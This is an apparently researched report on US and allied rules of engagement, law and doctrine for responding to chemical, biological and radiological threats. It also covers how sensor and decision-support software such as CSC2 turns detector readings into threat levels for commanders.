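# Rules of engagement and human judgement in AI-assisted military response to chemical, biological and radiological threats

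## The decisions a commander faces when a chemical, biological or radiological alarm sounds

Chemical, biological and radiological (CBR) defence protects military forces from poisons, disease agents and radioactive material, whether released by an enemy or by accident. Armed forces have long relied on detectors, weather data and trained specialists for warning. They are now linking the detectors to software that combines many readings and gives commanders a threat level, expressed as a category or as a probability that an attack is coming or under way. Rules of engagement (ROE), the directives in which a military authority sets out when, where and how its forces may use force, cover a commander's gravest responses, such as shooting down an aircraft. Protective doctrine and ordinary command authority cover the others.

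Military documents usually use the acronym CBRN, which also covers nuclear threats. Nuclear weapons have their own chain of command and body of law, and one can discuss the other three threats without them.

### What a commander can order

US air bases use colours to signal the danger of attack. McChord Air Force Base in Washington State told its personnel that alarm green means an attack is not probable. Alarm yellow means an attack is probable within 30 minutes, and people head for shelter. Alarm red, which can be sounded as a wavering siren, means an attack is imminent or has begun. Alarm black follows an attack when commanders expect or have found contamination. The details vary by theatre.

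Each colour goes with a level of what US forces call mission-oriented protective posture (MOPP). On land, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations in Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Environments* (2018), a person at MOPP 0 carries a mask and keeps the rest of the kit within arm's reach. The suit goes on at level 1, the boots at level 2, the mask and hood at level 3 and the gloves at level 4.

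Under the Department of the Air Force's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear (CBRN) Defense Program* (2026), the service's current instruction, specialists in a control centre recommend a colour-coded alarm condition and a MOPP level, using sensor data, intelligence, open sources and plume models (forecasts of where a cloud will drift). The wing operations centre, led by the installation commander or a delegate, then directs which alarm condition and MOPP level to adopt.

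The siren is the mildest response open to that commander. In rough order of gravity, the choices are:

1. Warn. Sound the alarm and pass the warning to neighbouring units, allies and the host nation.
2. Mask. Soldiers often do this without waiting for an order. In *FM 3-3*, an older US Army manual, the drill for a chemical or biological attack has everyone mask automatically, sound the alarm, decontaminate as needed and go to MOPP 4.
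3. Move or decontaminate. Leave the contaminated ground, shut down ventilation, wash people and aircraft.
4. Treat. Give antidotes or antibiotics, and isolate the sick if the disease is contagious.
5. Stop the delivery system. Shoot down the missile or drone, or halt the vehicle that carries the agent.
6. Strike the attacker. Hit the launcher, the depot or the headquarters behind the release.

Every protective step has drawbacks. Suits and masks slow every task, and a needless antidote can also do harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that full protection can significantly degrade what a force can do, and they want the joint force commander to make a calculated decision before imposing it. A commander can compromise by putting only part of a unit in full gear (split-MOPP), but the Department of the Air Force cautions that this could carry significant risk, depending on how the hazard behaves.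 Still, a commander can reverse an unnecessary order to mask, which is not possible once an interceptor has hit an airliner.

That difference in reversibility roughly matches the legal distinction between actions that use force and those that don't. Warning, masking, moving and treating use no force, so ROE have little to do with them, but stopping a delivery system or striking an attacker does use force. The two kinds of decision used to be more separate in practice, because CBR specialists concentrated on avoiding, surviving and cleaning up contamination. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's 2019 field manual, *FM 3-11*, the head of the Army's CBRN branch rejects that approach as too narrow and calls for "interdicting CBRN before employment". If armies try to stop an agent before anyone releases it, assessments made to protect troops will more often support a decision to shoot.

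### How the threats differ in time and evidence

Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. A person who breathes one in or absorbs it through the eyes can fall ill within minutes, though it acts more slowly through the skin. A commander therefore has to order protection at the first plausible sign and look for confirmation afterwards. Blisters from mustard agent, by contrast, may take several hours to appear. Military masks may give only limited protection against industrial chemicals, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff put immediate evacuation from the path of the cloud first. The commander therefore also needs to know what kind of substance set off the alarm, because masking and staying put may be the wrong choice if it came from a ruptured tank at a nearby chemical plant.

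Infections take much longer to cause symptoms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an incubation period of one to six days for anthrax and plague, and seven to 17 days for smallpox. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall in between, with inhaled botulinum toxin taking six to 36 hours. A biological attack may be over before the local commander knows of it, and in some cases it is detected only because people fall ill. The Joint Trauma System's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Injury Part 1*, a guideline for military clinicians, warns that the first suspicion of an attack will often rest on clinical signs alone.

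Doctors then have to tell an attack from an ordinary outbreak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list some clues:

- cases that peak within hours or days rather than building over weeks
- casualties who lie along the line of the recent wind
- fewer cases among people who worked in buildings with filtered air
- a disease that does not belong in the region.

By the time anyone has assembled such evidence, the aircraft or sprayer is gone, and the remaining decisions concern medicine and quarantine. The exception is an attack that someone sees arrive. If intelligence indicates that the enemy has biological weapons, the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it reasonable to react at first to any missile, shell or spray as if it might carry a biological agent.

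A hand-held meter shows within seconds how fast a person standing there would accumulate a radiation dose, but working out why the radiation is there can take much longer. Radioactive material in the wreckage of an explosion may come from a bomb built to scatter it, or from a hospital machine that an ordinary shell happened to hit. The immediate response is much the same in either case: spending less time near the source, keeping further away from it and putting walls or soil in between. Commanders also have to decide how much exposure a mission is worth, and at air bases specialists advise them on dose limits that reflect the risk they are prepared to accept.

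For all these hazards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff match the quality of the evidence to the weight of the decision:

| Identification | Who makes it | Confidence | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumptive | Ordinary units with field equipment | Low | Immediate tactical decisions |
| Field confirmatory | Technical units with better equipment | Moderate | Follow-on tactical decisions |
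| Theatre validation | Scientists in a fixed or mobile laboratory | High | Operational decisions |
| Definitive | Scientists in a nationally recognised laboratory | Highest | Strategic decisions |

The scale is sensible, but it measures only how sure anyone can be about the substance. Attribution, which means establishing who released the substance and whether they meant to, needs other evidence, such as missile tracks, intercepted messages and samples with an unbroken chain of custody. The Department of the Air Force counts attribution as part of CBRN response and expects it to be difficult, because the department regards China and Russia as adept at manipulating information to obstruct it.

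Some uses of force don't have to wait for laboratory results. A crew with an enemy ballistic missile on its radar doesn't need to know what the warhead contains, because the missile is an attack either way. A drone that trails mist over a field near the base is a much harder case, because whether it is an attack depends on what the mist contains, and the crew may have only a presumptive reading or none.

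### Rules of engagement, law, doctrine and orders

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, defines rules of engagement as directives from competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits within which US forces will start or continue combat. Lawyers help draft the rules, but commanders are ultimately responsible for them. The rules have a partly political purpose. A government may forbid its forces to hit a lawful target because it fears escalation or wants to keep foreign opinion on its side.

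The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaty and customary rules that bind all parties to a war. Rules of engagement can be stricter than this law but cannot permit what it forbids. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. All three apply to a strike on a chemical depot, since the blast may send the contents into the nearest town.

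Doctrine is authoritative advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect commanders to follow their doctrine unless the commander judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. *Doctrine Update*, an undated list from the U.S. Army Maneuver Support Center of Excellence, shows the 2018 edition of that doctrine as under revision. Compliance with a service instruction, such as the Air Force's, is mandatory, and only designated authorities can waive its requirements. An order is narrower and directs particular people to do a particular thing.

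For example, the law of armed conflict allows the crew of a missile-defence battery guarding an air base to shoot down an incoming enemy missile. Doctrine describes how to position the launchers and share warnings with the base. An order puts the crew on duty on a given night. The rules of engagement determine whether the crew may fire on its own judgement or must first ask someone more senior, and that is where a threat level assigned by a machine could make the most difference.

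### Why a reply in kind is unlawful

For much of the twentieth century, a state attacked with gas could plan to retaliate with gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but many governments joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Two later treaties removed that option for their members, which include nearly all states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its members have since agreed that it also bans their use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of chemical weapons "under any circumstances", including against a state that used them first or never joined. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so chlorine from a water-treatment works becomes one when someone releases it to injure people.

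No comparable treaty specifically covers radiological weapons. An army that wanted to scatter radioactive material would still have to comply with the general law of armed conflict, and the rule of distinction between civilians and military targets alone would be very hard to follow with a contaminant that drifts. Nearly every commander who strikes the attacker would therefore use conventional weapons. Neither convention prohibits or authorizes such a strike.

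### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A program that turns detector readings into a threat level is a decision-support system, even if its errors lead to deaths. Much of the public argument over military AI concerns autonomous weapons, and rules written for those weapons do not automatically apply to a warning program.

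"Human control" can also mean either that a person must approve an action before it happens (in engineers' terms, a human "in the loop") or that the system acts unless a person stops it (a human "on the loop"). Suppose software at the air base concludes that nerve agent is drifting towards the flight line. If an officer has to approve the alarm and is busy on another call, the siren stays silent and people may breathe the agent. If the officer can only cancel the alarm, the siren sounds, perhaps for nothing. The second design is probably better for a siren, because delay can kill and a false alarm is recoverable. An interceptor aimed at a drone of unknown origin should instead require approval, so that it does not fire if the officer is inattentive, though holding fire is more dangerous if the drone is carrying sarin.

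An officer who has ten seconds to decide, and who sees only one coloured box on a screen and not the readings behind it, has the formal power to refuse approval but little basis for doing so.

No armed force appears to have published ROE for AI-assisted response to CBR threats. Unpublished rules may exist, since governments keep much of their ROE secret and the United States classifies large parts of its standing rules. Without published rules, most of the useful evidence comes from air defence, targeting and other fields where people already act on machine assessments, and it may not fully apply to a chemical alarm.

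The first questions are who may currently order each response and what the software can infer from its sensors. People disagree about whether the existing rules are enough for such systems. Part of the dispute is about authority. If a standing order lets a junior officer fire once the threat level reaches "high", whoever sets the threshold for "high" has acquired some of the commander's power. Another part is about whether a tired crew in masks will notice that the machine is wrong. How far a positive detection can justify force is also unsettled, because it identifies a substance but not an enemy. If the assessment turns out to be false, someone must be accountable to the civilians downwind, who probably had no masks, and to the soldiers who acted on it.

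## Who decides under the existing rules

The Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) are the default rules for US forces outside the United States, unless a mission adds to them or restricts them. The Secretary of Defense approves them, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. Most of the public text comes from a copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released, without its classified passages, to John Greenewald, who runs the online archive The Black Vault.

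That copy, numbered CJCSI 3121.01B, dates from June 2005, before cheap drones reached the battlefield, and no successor has surfaced. Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, gives 2005 as the year of the latest update to rules first published in 1994. A Military.com article, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), still treated the 2005 instruction as the main basis of US practice in March 2026, after Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War), had derided "stupid rules of engagement". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official index, a web page titled *Instructions* and last updated in January 2026, skips from number 3110.08G to 3125.01D. It lists neither the 2005 rules nor a replacement, probably because the Joint Staff limits their release, so a secret revision is possible. The Secretary can also change what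 forces may do through orders for a particular mission, without changing the standing rules.

### Self-defence

Under the SROE, unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. The right does not come from a higher headquarters, so a higher headquarters cannot take it away. Because defense is also an obligation, a commander who does nothing while an enemy gasses the unit has failed in a duty. The right also covers defending other US forces nearby. Individual soldiers may defend themselves too, but their commander can limit this, for example by telling a platoon to hold fire until the lieutenant gives the order.

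One of two things has to happen before anyone may use force in self-defence:

- A hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the authorities have designated. Force that directly impedes the mission also counts, so contaminating a runway to keep aircraft on the ground would probably qualify even if nobody fell ill.
- Demonstrated hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent use of force against any of them, or the threat of force to impede the mission.

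The most important word in the SROE for a warning system is "imminent". Whether a threat is imminent is judged on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time, and that judgement "may be made at any level", so a sergeant can make it. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a commander need not wait until a sprayer's nozzle opens.

A threat level produced by software would be one of the facts known at the time, along with the weather, the intelligence reports and what the sentry saw. The public text does not rank it above or below the others. The test also depends on what US forces knew when they acted, not what investigators discovered later, so a commander who fires on a reading that turns out to be false has not necessarily broken the rules.

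Self-defence has limits even when its conditions are met. If time allows, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to stop. The unit may use force only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues. This includes pursuing an attacker who is still a threat. The force may be heavier than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. The Department of Defense cautions against confusing this standard with the effort to limit civilian harm in an offensive, which is closer to the proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict.

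The SROE also contain examples of behaviour that may reveal hostile intent by ships, aircraft and satellites. The released copy omits nearly all of them but retains the warnings that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case and that the chart for space operations is not meant to be a "checklist". Commanders are supposed to use their best judgement along with intelligence, political and military factors and technical capabilities. A rule that equated a "high" reading on a screen with hostile intent would fit badly with that approach.

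For aircraft and drones, the public text includes some reasons to hesitate before firing. The object may be hard to identify or have people on board, and it may be a civilian aircraft, a defector, a lost or damaged plane, or one whose crew has lost control to hijackers. US forces should try to identify anything unknown that approaches defended airspace. They can do this by sight, by radio, by checking flight plans, by electronic interrogation or by studying its track, and they should send up a pilot to look at it when they can. These methods suit an airliner much better than a small drone, which may have no flight plan, transponder or crew to answer the radio. The conditions under which aircrews or an area air defence commander may then open fire remain secret.

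### Wider and narrower powers

Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops no longer need to see a hostile act or hostile intent before attacking it. As the military lawyers' handbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* explains, the basis for attack then shifts from conduct to status. Troops may attack members of that force who are doing nothing threatening, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. That protection would cover an enemy soldier incapacitated by his own leaking shell. A classified appendix lists the officials who can declare a force hostile.

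A crew needs no detector reading to justify shooting at a declared hostile force's drone, even if the drone has sprayed nothing. The drone's payload still affects how people on the ground protect themselves, and perhaps where the crew would prefer to bring it down.

A commander's own right of self-defence covers only US forces. Under the SROE, defending allied troops or foreign civilians is collective self-defence, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize. Suppose a drone is spraying something upwind of an allied barracks ten kilometres from an American base. The American commander can warn the allies immediately, but may shoot on their behalf only if either official has already designated them for protection. That designation is probably in place on a joint deployment, but it is less certain for a nearby town. Even when American civilians live in the town, the host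 nation has the main responsibility for defending them under the SROE.

Supplemental measures adapt the standing rules to a mission by either permitting weapons, tactics or operations that are otherwise prohibited or restricting the use of force. The Secretary of Defense reserves the power to grant some permissions, numbered 001 to 099, and leaves others to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region such as Europe or the Pacific. Lower-level commanders can impose restrictions themselves unless a higher authority objects. If they restrict rules that the Secretary has approved, they must report this to the Secretary as soon as practicable.

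The default between these two kinds is permissive. A commander may use any lawful means available to accomplish the mission, unless a weapon or tactic needs higher approval or a measure restricts it. So a colonel who wants missile crews near a city to ask before engaging drones has to issue a restriction, because without one they are free to fire. Measures can also spell out a permission for clarity. A rule that let a crew fire whenever software showed a set threat level would probably be a measure of this sort. It would be a form of pre-delegation, meaning permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met.

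Supplemental measures govern force used to accomplish a mission and never limit a commander's right to defend the unit. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the line between self-defence and accomplishing a mission is not always clear. Shooting down a drone that is spraying nerve agent on one's own troops is plainly self-defence. Destroying the workshop where someone fills the drones looks more like a mission, so a commander may need permission for it that shooting down the drone did not require.

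### Inside the United States

The SROE govern air and maritime defence of the US homeland. Most other military work on US soil falls under a companion set, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force (SRUF), which cover help to civil authorities, defence of the homeland on land, and security at military installations. The SRUF also cover installation security abroad, so unless the Secretary decides otherwise, a missile crew at an overseas air base works under the SROE while the guard at the gate works under the SRUF.

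The SRUF are much stricter. Force is normally a last resort and should be the minimum necessary. A weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve needs the Secretary's permission, whereas abroad it is allowed by default. Troops may use deadly force only when all lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used, and in self-defence they must also reasonably believe that a person poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The rules are looser in one respect, since troops may use deadly force to protect nearby civilians without a separate designation by the President or the Secretary, if that relates directly to their assigned mission.

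They also list chemical agents as an example of "inherently dangerous property", meaning property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury in the wrong hands. The commander on the scene can put property in this category, and troops may use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent its theft or sabotage. A guard could therefore lawfully shoot someone carrying off a canister of nerve agent before any of it had leaked or any detector had sounded. Biological cultures and strong radioactive sources are not among the published examples, but the definition seems wide enough to include them.

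Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026), drawing on reporting by Breaking Defense, describes separate guidance on defending against drones that Hegseth signed in December 2025. Earlier rules limited base commanders to threats above military property. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line, although the department expects them to work with the relevant authorities first. Unauthorized surveillance of a designated site now counts as a threat in itself. Each installation had 60 days to produce its own operating procedures, which may matter more to a crew than the national policy. The change is useful against a chemical attack because a drone can release an agent upwind without crossing the fence.

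After a release on US soil, the armed forces mostly assist. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say their instruction on CBRN incidents in the homeland covers what is necessary to save lives, protect property and the environment, and meet basic human needs. Law enforcement, led by the FBI, is responsible for finding the culprit. Federal law (10 U.S.C. 282) lets the Attorney General ask the Secretary of Defense for help in an emergency involving chemical or biological weapons, but generally bars troops from taking part in arrests and searches unless lives are in immediate danger.

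### The President's control of tear gas

Riot control agents such as CS (the usual tear gas) are the only chemicals that US forces still keep for use against people. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using them as a method of warfare. Executive Order 11850, which President Gerald Ford signed in 1975, renounces their first use in war except "in defensive military modes to save lives". Even then, the President must approve their use in advance. The order's examples of permitted uses include controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrew in remote areas, and dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen. It also restricts herbicides.

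The United States maintains that these defensive uses are compatible with the convention, but many other governments read the ban more strictly. Such uses also carry a practical risk, because troops caught in a cloud of irritant gas may report a chemical attack before learning that the gas is only CS.

The approval a commander needs to use riot control agents depends on the setting. Under the SRUF, troops in operations other than war may already use service-issued pepper spray and CS. For a peacetime mission abroad, the copy of the SROE released by the Department of Defense includes a sample message in which a task-force commander, worried about crime around the force's facilities, asks a combatant commander for authority to use riot control agents under measure 110. In war, the decision goes to the President. Few other weapons this mild need approval from so high a level. An adviser or software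 that proposes tear gas to clear a crowd from a contaminated site would have to take into account whose approval is needed.

### Who orders protection

None of these rules prevents a soldier from putting on a mask, and leaders at very low levels of command can order protection. On an air base, the installation commander sets the protective posture. In the field, a higher headquarters usually sets a minimum level, and a leader closer to the danger can go above it.

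Soldiers put on their masks without waiting for orders or proof when they hear a chemical alarm, see a suspicious mist or spray, come under a bombardment that might carry an agent, or notice symptoms in themselves or others. A private can put a whole company into masks by shouting a one-word warning. The Army trains soldiers to get the mask on within nine seconds.

Soldiers must stay masked until their leader gives the all-clear. In the Army's long-standing drill, the leader first has the air tested. If a detector kit finds no agent, one or two soldiers move into the shade and unmask for five minutes. They then mask again, and the others watch them for symptoms for ten minutes. They use the shade because bright light shrinks the pupils, which is also an early sign of nerve agent exposure. Without a kit, the drill takes longer. The chosen soldiers first break the mask's seal for 15 seconds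 with their eyes open, then take a few breaths before removing the mask.

A junior person may raise the level of protection on suspicion, but lowering it takes a more senior person and evidence. A junior person may also be the first to act in self-defence, but suspicion is not enough to justify it. A soldier who puts on a mask because of a farmer's pesticide has wasted some time and effort, but one who shoots the farmer needs to have seen something that looked like an attack.

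Treatment decisions follow their own chain of authority, in which commanders order antibiotics or preventive drugs on medical advice. When the only available drug is still experimental, US law ordinarily requires the service member's informed consent, and only the President can waive that requirement for a military operation.

Joint doctrine has four grades of identification, but the public part of the SROE doesn't require any particular grade before a commander finds a hostile act. Even the lowest grade, presumptive, supports immediate tactical decisions, which in the ordinary sense include shooting down a drone. Yet even a definitive identification of the substance wouldn't amount to a hostile act. The commander also has to make a judgement about the attacker, and there is no published rule for combining the two judgements.

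### Three cases

Suppose an American unit is deployed abroad, outside US territory. No one has declared any local force hostile, and no supplemental measures apply.

| | Drone seen spraying nearby | Toxic cloud, no visible source | Cluster of sick soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a target? | Yes, the drone; perhaps not its operator | No | No |
| Is it a hostile act or hostile intent? | Depends on the mist and the drone's behaviour | Unknown; could be an accident | Unknown; could be a natural outbreak |
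| Is the threat still under way? | Yes, while it sprays or can spray again | The hazard is; an attack may not be | Any release is probably over |
| Who orders protection? | Anyone masks; the commander sets the posture | The same, and the commander may move the unit | The commander, on medical advice |
| May the unit use force? | Yes, if the facts point to an attack | Not yet | Not on this evidence |

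**The drone.** The unit masks at once, without waiting to identify the mist. Using force requires a hostile act or hostile intent, and the commander has not yet established either. Farmers in many countries spray crops by drone, and a drone flying up and down an orchard in straight rows is probably doing that. The assessment changes if it flies upwind of the unit and follows when the unit moves, or if intelligence has warned that a local group has a toxic agent. If a detector then alarms or soldiers start to choke, the commander has good grounds to call the spraying a hostile act, even though the reading is only presumptive, because the unit could be dead before a laboratory confirmed it.

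If the drone has not started to spray, the commander must rely on hostile intent, which is harder to judge from a drone's behaviour than from a pilot's. There is nobody on board to warn, though a unit with a jammer could try jamming the drone first. Mistakenly bringing down a drone is less serious than bringing down a crewed aircraft, but a falling drone can still spill its tank over the unit or a nearby village.

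A drone that has emptied its tank and is flying home may no longer be committing a hostile act, so the crew may lose the right to use force against it. If the crew has reason to think the drone will refill and return, the threat continues and the crew may still pursue it. The same reasoning applies to the drone's operator, if someone can find them. If a competent authority had already declared the drone's owners hostile, most of this analysis would be unnecessary, and the crew would only have to establish that the drone belonged to those owners.

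Even when a detector correctly identifies a gas cloud, the unit may not be allowed to use force. Soldiers put on masks, the commander moves them out of its path, and the unit warns its neighbours. A hostile act may have taken place, but self-defence is a response to a force that is attacking or threatening to attack, and nobody has found one. The gas might have come from a shell that landed out of sight or from a damaged factory.

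The commander can look for the source. If a patrol in protective gear finds a truck with its cylinders open and men with rifles standing beside it, there is a target and probably a hostile act in progress. The SROE passages on computer attacks, where the attacker is also usually out of sight, seem to take a similar approach, since the few surviving words refer to actions to identify the source of the hostile act. Unit self-defence no longer covers bombing a suspected launch site hours later if the attack has ended and no other is imminent. National leaders make that decision, as they did for the US strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018.

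If a force in the area had been declared hostile, US troops could attack it because of that status, whether or not it had released the gas. A commander might then be tempted to treat permission to attack as proof that the force was responsible for the release.

If twenty soldiers report to the base clinic with fever and chest pain over two days, the first decisions are medical: taking samples, starting treatment, and isolating the patients if the illness might spread. Under Department of Defense policy, the installation commander can declare a public health emergency and restrict movement on the base, with advice from a designated medical officer. The host government remains responsible for local civilians off the base.

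The cluster alone provides little basis for using force, because doctors have not established that it is an attack, no attacker has been identified, and whatever caused it probably happened days ago. Laboratory confirmation of anthrax would strengthen the evidence for a deliberate release but would not show that another was coming. The case for self-defence changes only if separate evidence, such as an intercepted message or a second sprayer in a garage, points to a further attack by particular people. The illness would then help to show that they intended to carry it out.

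A single threat level could be "high" in all three cases, and that would fairly describe the danger to the unit each time. The orchard case is the only one in which it might help to justify a shot.

### Allies with different rules

Comparison with other countries is difficult because most publish even less than the United States. In the foreword to its *Rules of Engagement Handbook*, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, complains that security classifications often hinder the sharing of ROE experience and good practice. The handbook, first published in 2009 and drafted by specialists from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, is an attempt to overcome this problem. It offers non-binding model rules that planners can adapt. *Rules of Engagement* recommends the handbook for exercises with allies. The staffs draft a set of exercise rules, legal and political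 advisers from each country review each rule, and the result is a matrix showing where the countries agree and disagree.

The Handbook distinguishes individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others and national self-defence, and acknowledges that governments disagree about their scope. The United States and some other governments regard unit self-defence as a right and a duty, while others regard it only as a right. Some let a higher authority limit a unit commander's right to use it, but the US SROE do not.

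NATO's catalogue of rules, the Military Committee document MC 362/1, is not openly published, but legal writers have quoted enough of it to show how it works. The North Atlantic Council approves the rules for each operation by consensus, and member states can then add caveats that restrict their own troops further. NATO leaves self-defence to national law and describes it as a response to an attack or an imminent attack. Hostile intent that falls short of an imminent attack comes under separate rules, which the Council has to authorize. Some allies therefore need additional permission, which they may not have, for much of what an American lieutenant would call self-defence.

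English criminal law applies to British service personnel abroad. It allows reasonable force in self-defence, judged on the circumstances as the person honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was mistaken. Card Alpha, which British soldiers have carried for operations short of war, permits them to open fire on a person who is committing or about to commit an act likely to endanger life, when there is no other way to prevent the danger. "About to commit" seems narrower than the American definition of imminence.

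When American troops serve under a multinational commander, they follow the coalition's rules for the mission if the Secretary of Defense orders it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. If the two appear to conflict, they refer the question up the US chain of command and follow US rules until they have an answer. An American crew and an allied crew at a shared air base could therefore see the same drone and the same threat level on the same display, but be under different rules about when to fire. The Americans might be allowed to fire on hostile intent while the allied crew still had to wait for an imminent attack or for permission from its own government.

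## How software turns sensor readings into a threat level

A long chain of sensors and software produces the threat level that two crews see on a shared display. Each step adds assumptions, and very few of them are visible in the final colour or number.

### From the first trace to the map

In *Developing CBRN Situational Understanding for Decision Support* (2026), the US Army research chemist Alan Samuels describes how the chain's designers intend it to work. It begins with health surveillance because an enemy might secretly contaminate food, water or air before open fighting starts. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in a wastewater sample without choosing a suspect germ in advance, and may find a disease well before patients go to a clinic. Wearable monitors can also give early hints that soldiers are falling ill. Neither method shows whether an outbreak was deliberate.

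In open war, most chemical or biological weapons would arrive by shell, rocket, missile or drone. Air-defence radar can spot the weapon in flight and direct where other sensors point, which is called cueing. One such sensor is a hyperspectral camera, which records light in many narrow bands. Each gas leaves a characteristic pattern in the light, and software compares the pattern in every pixel with a library of known chemicals. A well-cued camera can identify a gas almost at once.

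For droplets and particles, the Army is turning to LIDAR (light detection and ranging), which fires laser pulses and measures the light that bounces back. Samuels reproduces a scan showing two plumes. The thin one came from a burning tyre, and the broader, denser one came from a moving vehicle spraying a harmless stand-in for a biological agent. The scan mapped the position, shape and density of both plumes, but someone still had to find out what was in them. LIDAR can guide a drone into a cloud to test it or bring back a sample. Where hills or buildings block the view, troops can leave cheap microsensors along a road or across a stretch of ground.

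All these readings go to CBRN Support to Command and Control (CSC2), a US program that puts them on the digital maps each service already uses. CSC2 combines chemical and radiological readings with weather and location data (Burkhalter, 2023, *CBRN Defense, Computer Software, and Command Decisions*). It is meant to help commanders whether or not they have a CBRN specialist on staff. Units without a specialist need that help most, but they are also the least likely to notice a strange reading.

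CSC2 displays the sensor readings and uses them to estimate the source of a release, including where it happened and how much came out. It then projects where the wind will carry the cloud. According to *CSC2 Moves Full Speed Ahead on the Software Acquisition Pathway* (Hillman, 2024), it builds on two older programs: the Joint Effects Model, which predicts hazards, and the Joint Warning and Reporting Network, which passes on warnings.

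NATO forces exchange such warnings in six standard message types, which the software company Systematic lists on its website. A CBRN 1 message reports a first detection, and a CBRN 2 contains evaluated data. A CBRN 3 warns of the area where staff expect contamination, and a CBRN 5 marks where teams have found it. The difference between expected and confirmed contamination matters to anyone choosing a route, but a map that shows both as a red patch can hide it.

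Samuels, Burkhalter, Hillman and Danfelt describe CSC2 in the most detail, and Danfelt's 2026 article covers its newest links, but none of them mentions a single overall score for the probability of an attack. A commercial product from the American firm PSI comes closer. In *CB-SIGMA*, PSI advertises algorithms that turn readings from a network of chemical and biological sensors into an "aggregate threat confidence".

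### What is in use and what is still experimental

The older software is in service. Watterson, an Army CBRN specialist, reported some years ago that both predecessor programs were running on selected command systems. The status of CSC2 is less clear. The program received approval to begin planning in March 2022 and moved to execution that May. In August 2023 developers showed users from several services that they could send sensor data from the field to the services' own maps. Samuels refers to deployed systems that the program keeps updating, so some parts of CSC2 are probably in use.

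Other parts are not ready. Danfelt (2026) reports in *CSC2 'Breaks Out' at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* that in June 2026 engineers connected CSC2 to Lattice, the defence company Anduril's command software, at a point where Lattice serves air defence. The Army still planned rigorous testing before operational use. If the link works, hazard warnings will travel over the same network as the data used to aim interceptors.

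Very little of this clearly involves machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Matching a gas against a library and calculating how a cloud drifts don't require it. Burkhalter mentions artificial intelligence only in connection with medicines, and Danfelt doesn't mention it. CSC2 may well use machine learning somewhere, but its public descriptions don't establish that.

The clearer examples are mostly research or prototypes:

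- Scientists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained a neural network to classify plumes in photographs, as DVIDS's *Finding Data in the Drift* (2024), a story from the US military's media service, explains. They used pictures of volcanic eruptions. Early results were good on volcanoes, which is some way from showing that the network can recognize nerve agent over a battlefield.
- In the U.S. Army's *Autonomy in Action*, the service describes an effort to put CBRN sensors on drones and ground robots, using AI and machine learning. The Army calls it rapid prototyping and fielding.
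- An Army laboratory in Maryland feeds measurements of airborne particles into models that could let detectors adapt to new conditions, according to Bunja (2025), in *Army Lab Provides Warfighters with Enhanced Aerosol Detection Capabilities and AI/ML Models*.

Low-cost chemical detectors and new sequencing tools are also at the demonstration stage in the US budget, according to *Chemical and Biological Defense Program Dem Val*, a summary on the federal spending tracker HigherGov.

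Malaysia may get an AI product into service sooner. Brigadier-General Sharuddin Mohd Noh told Malay Mail (2026) that its forces expect a mobile command centre with Finnish "AI-powered threat prediction software" by 2027. He said it could detect a threat, predict the exposed area and start a response in seconds. It had not yet been delivered, and he gave no test results.

### What two US tests can show

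In 2018, the Army tested a hyperspectral camera at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Shells burst in the air and released polyethylene glycol, a low-toxicity substitute for a warfare agent. The camera used radar data on where the shells would arrive. Samuels publishes two images in which the software has coloured the cloud red, from bursts at 2.5 km and 5.1 km.

The images show that radar can cue the camera in time and that the camera can pick out a chemical already in its library, but they provide little evidence of reliability. A camera that missed half of all releases would still detect two out of two a quarter of the time, and the images may be the best from a longer series. Samuels gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. To measure false alarms, the testers would have had to point the camera at many bursts, fires and dust clouds that contained none of the chemical.

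The second test was about connections between systems. In September 2025, 27 soldiers of varied specialties and experience tried seven CBRN reconnaissance systems together at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. DVIDS's *Orchestrated for Impact* says the event lasted two and a half weeks and took more than a year to plan. Some systems were close to a purchasing milestone and others were at an early stage. The organizers reported that the systems worked together successfully, and they collected the soldiers' comments early enough to change the designs.

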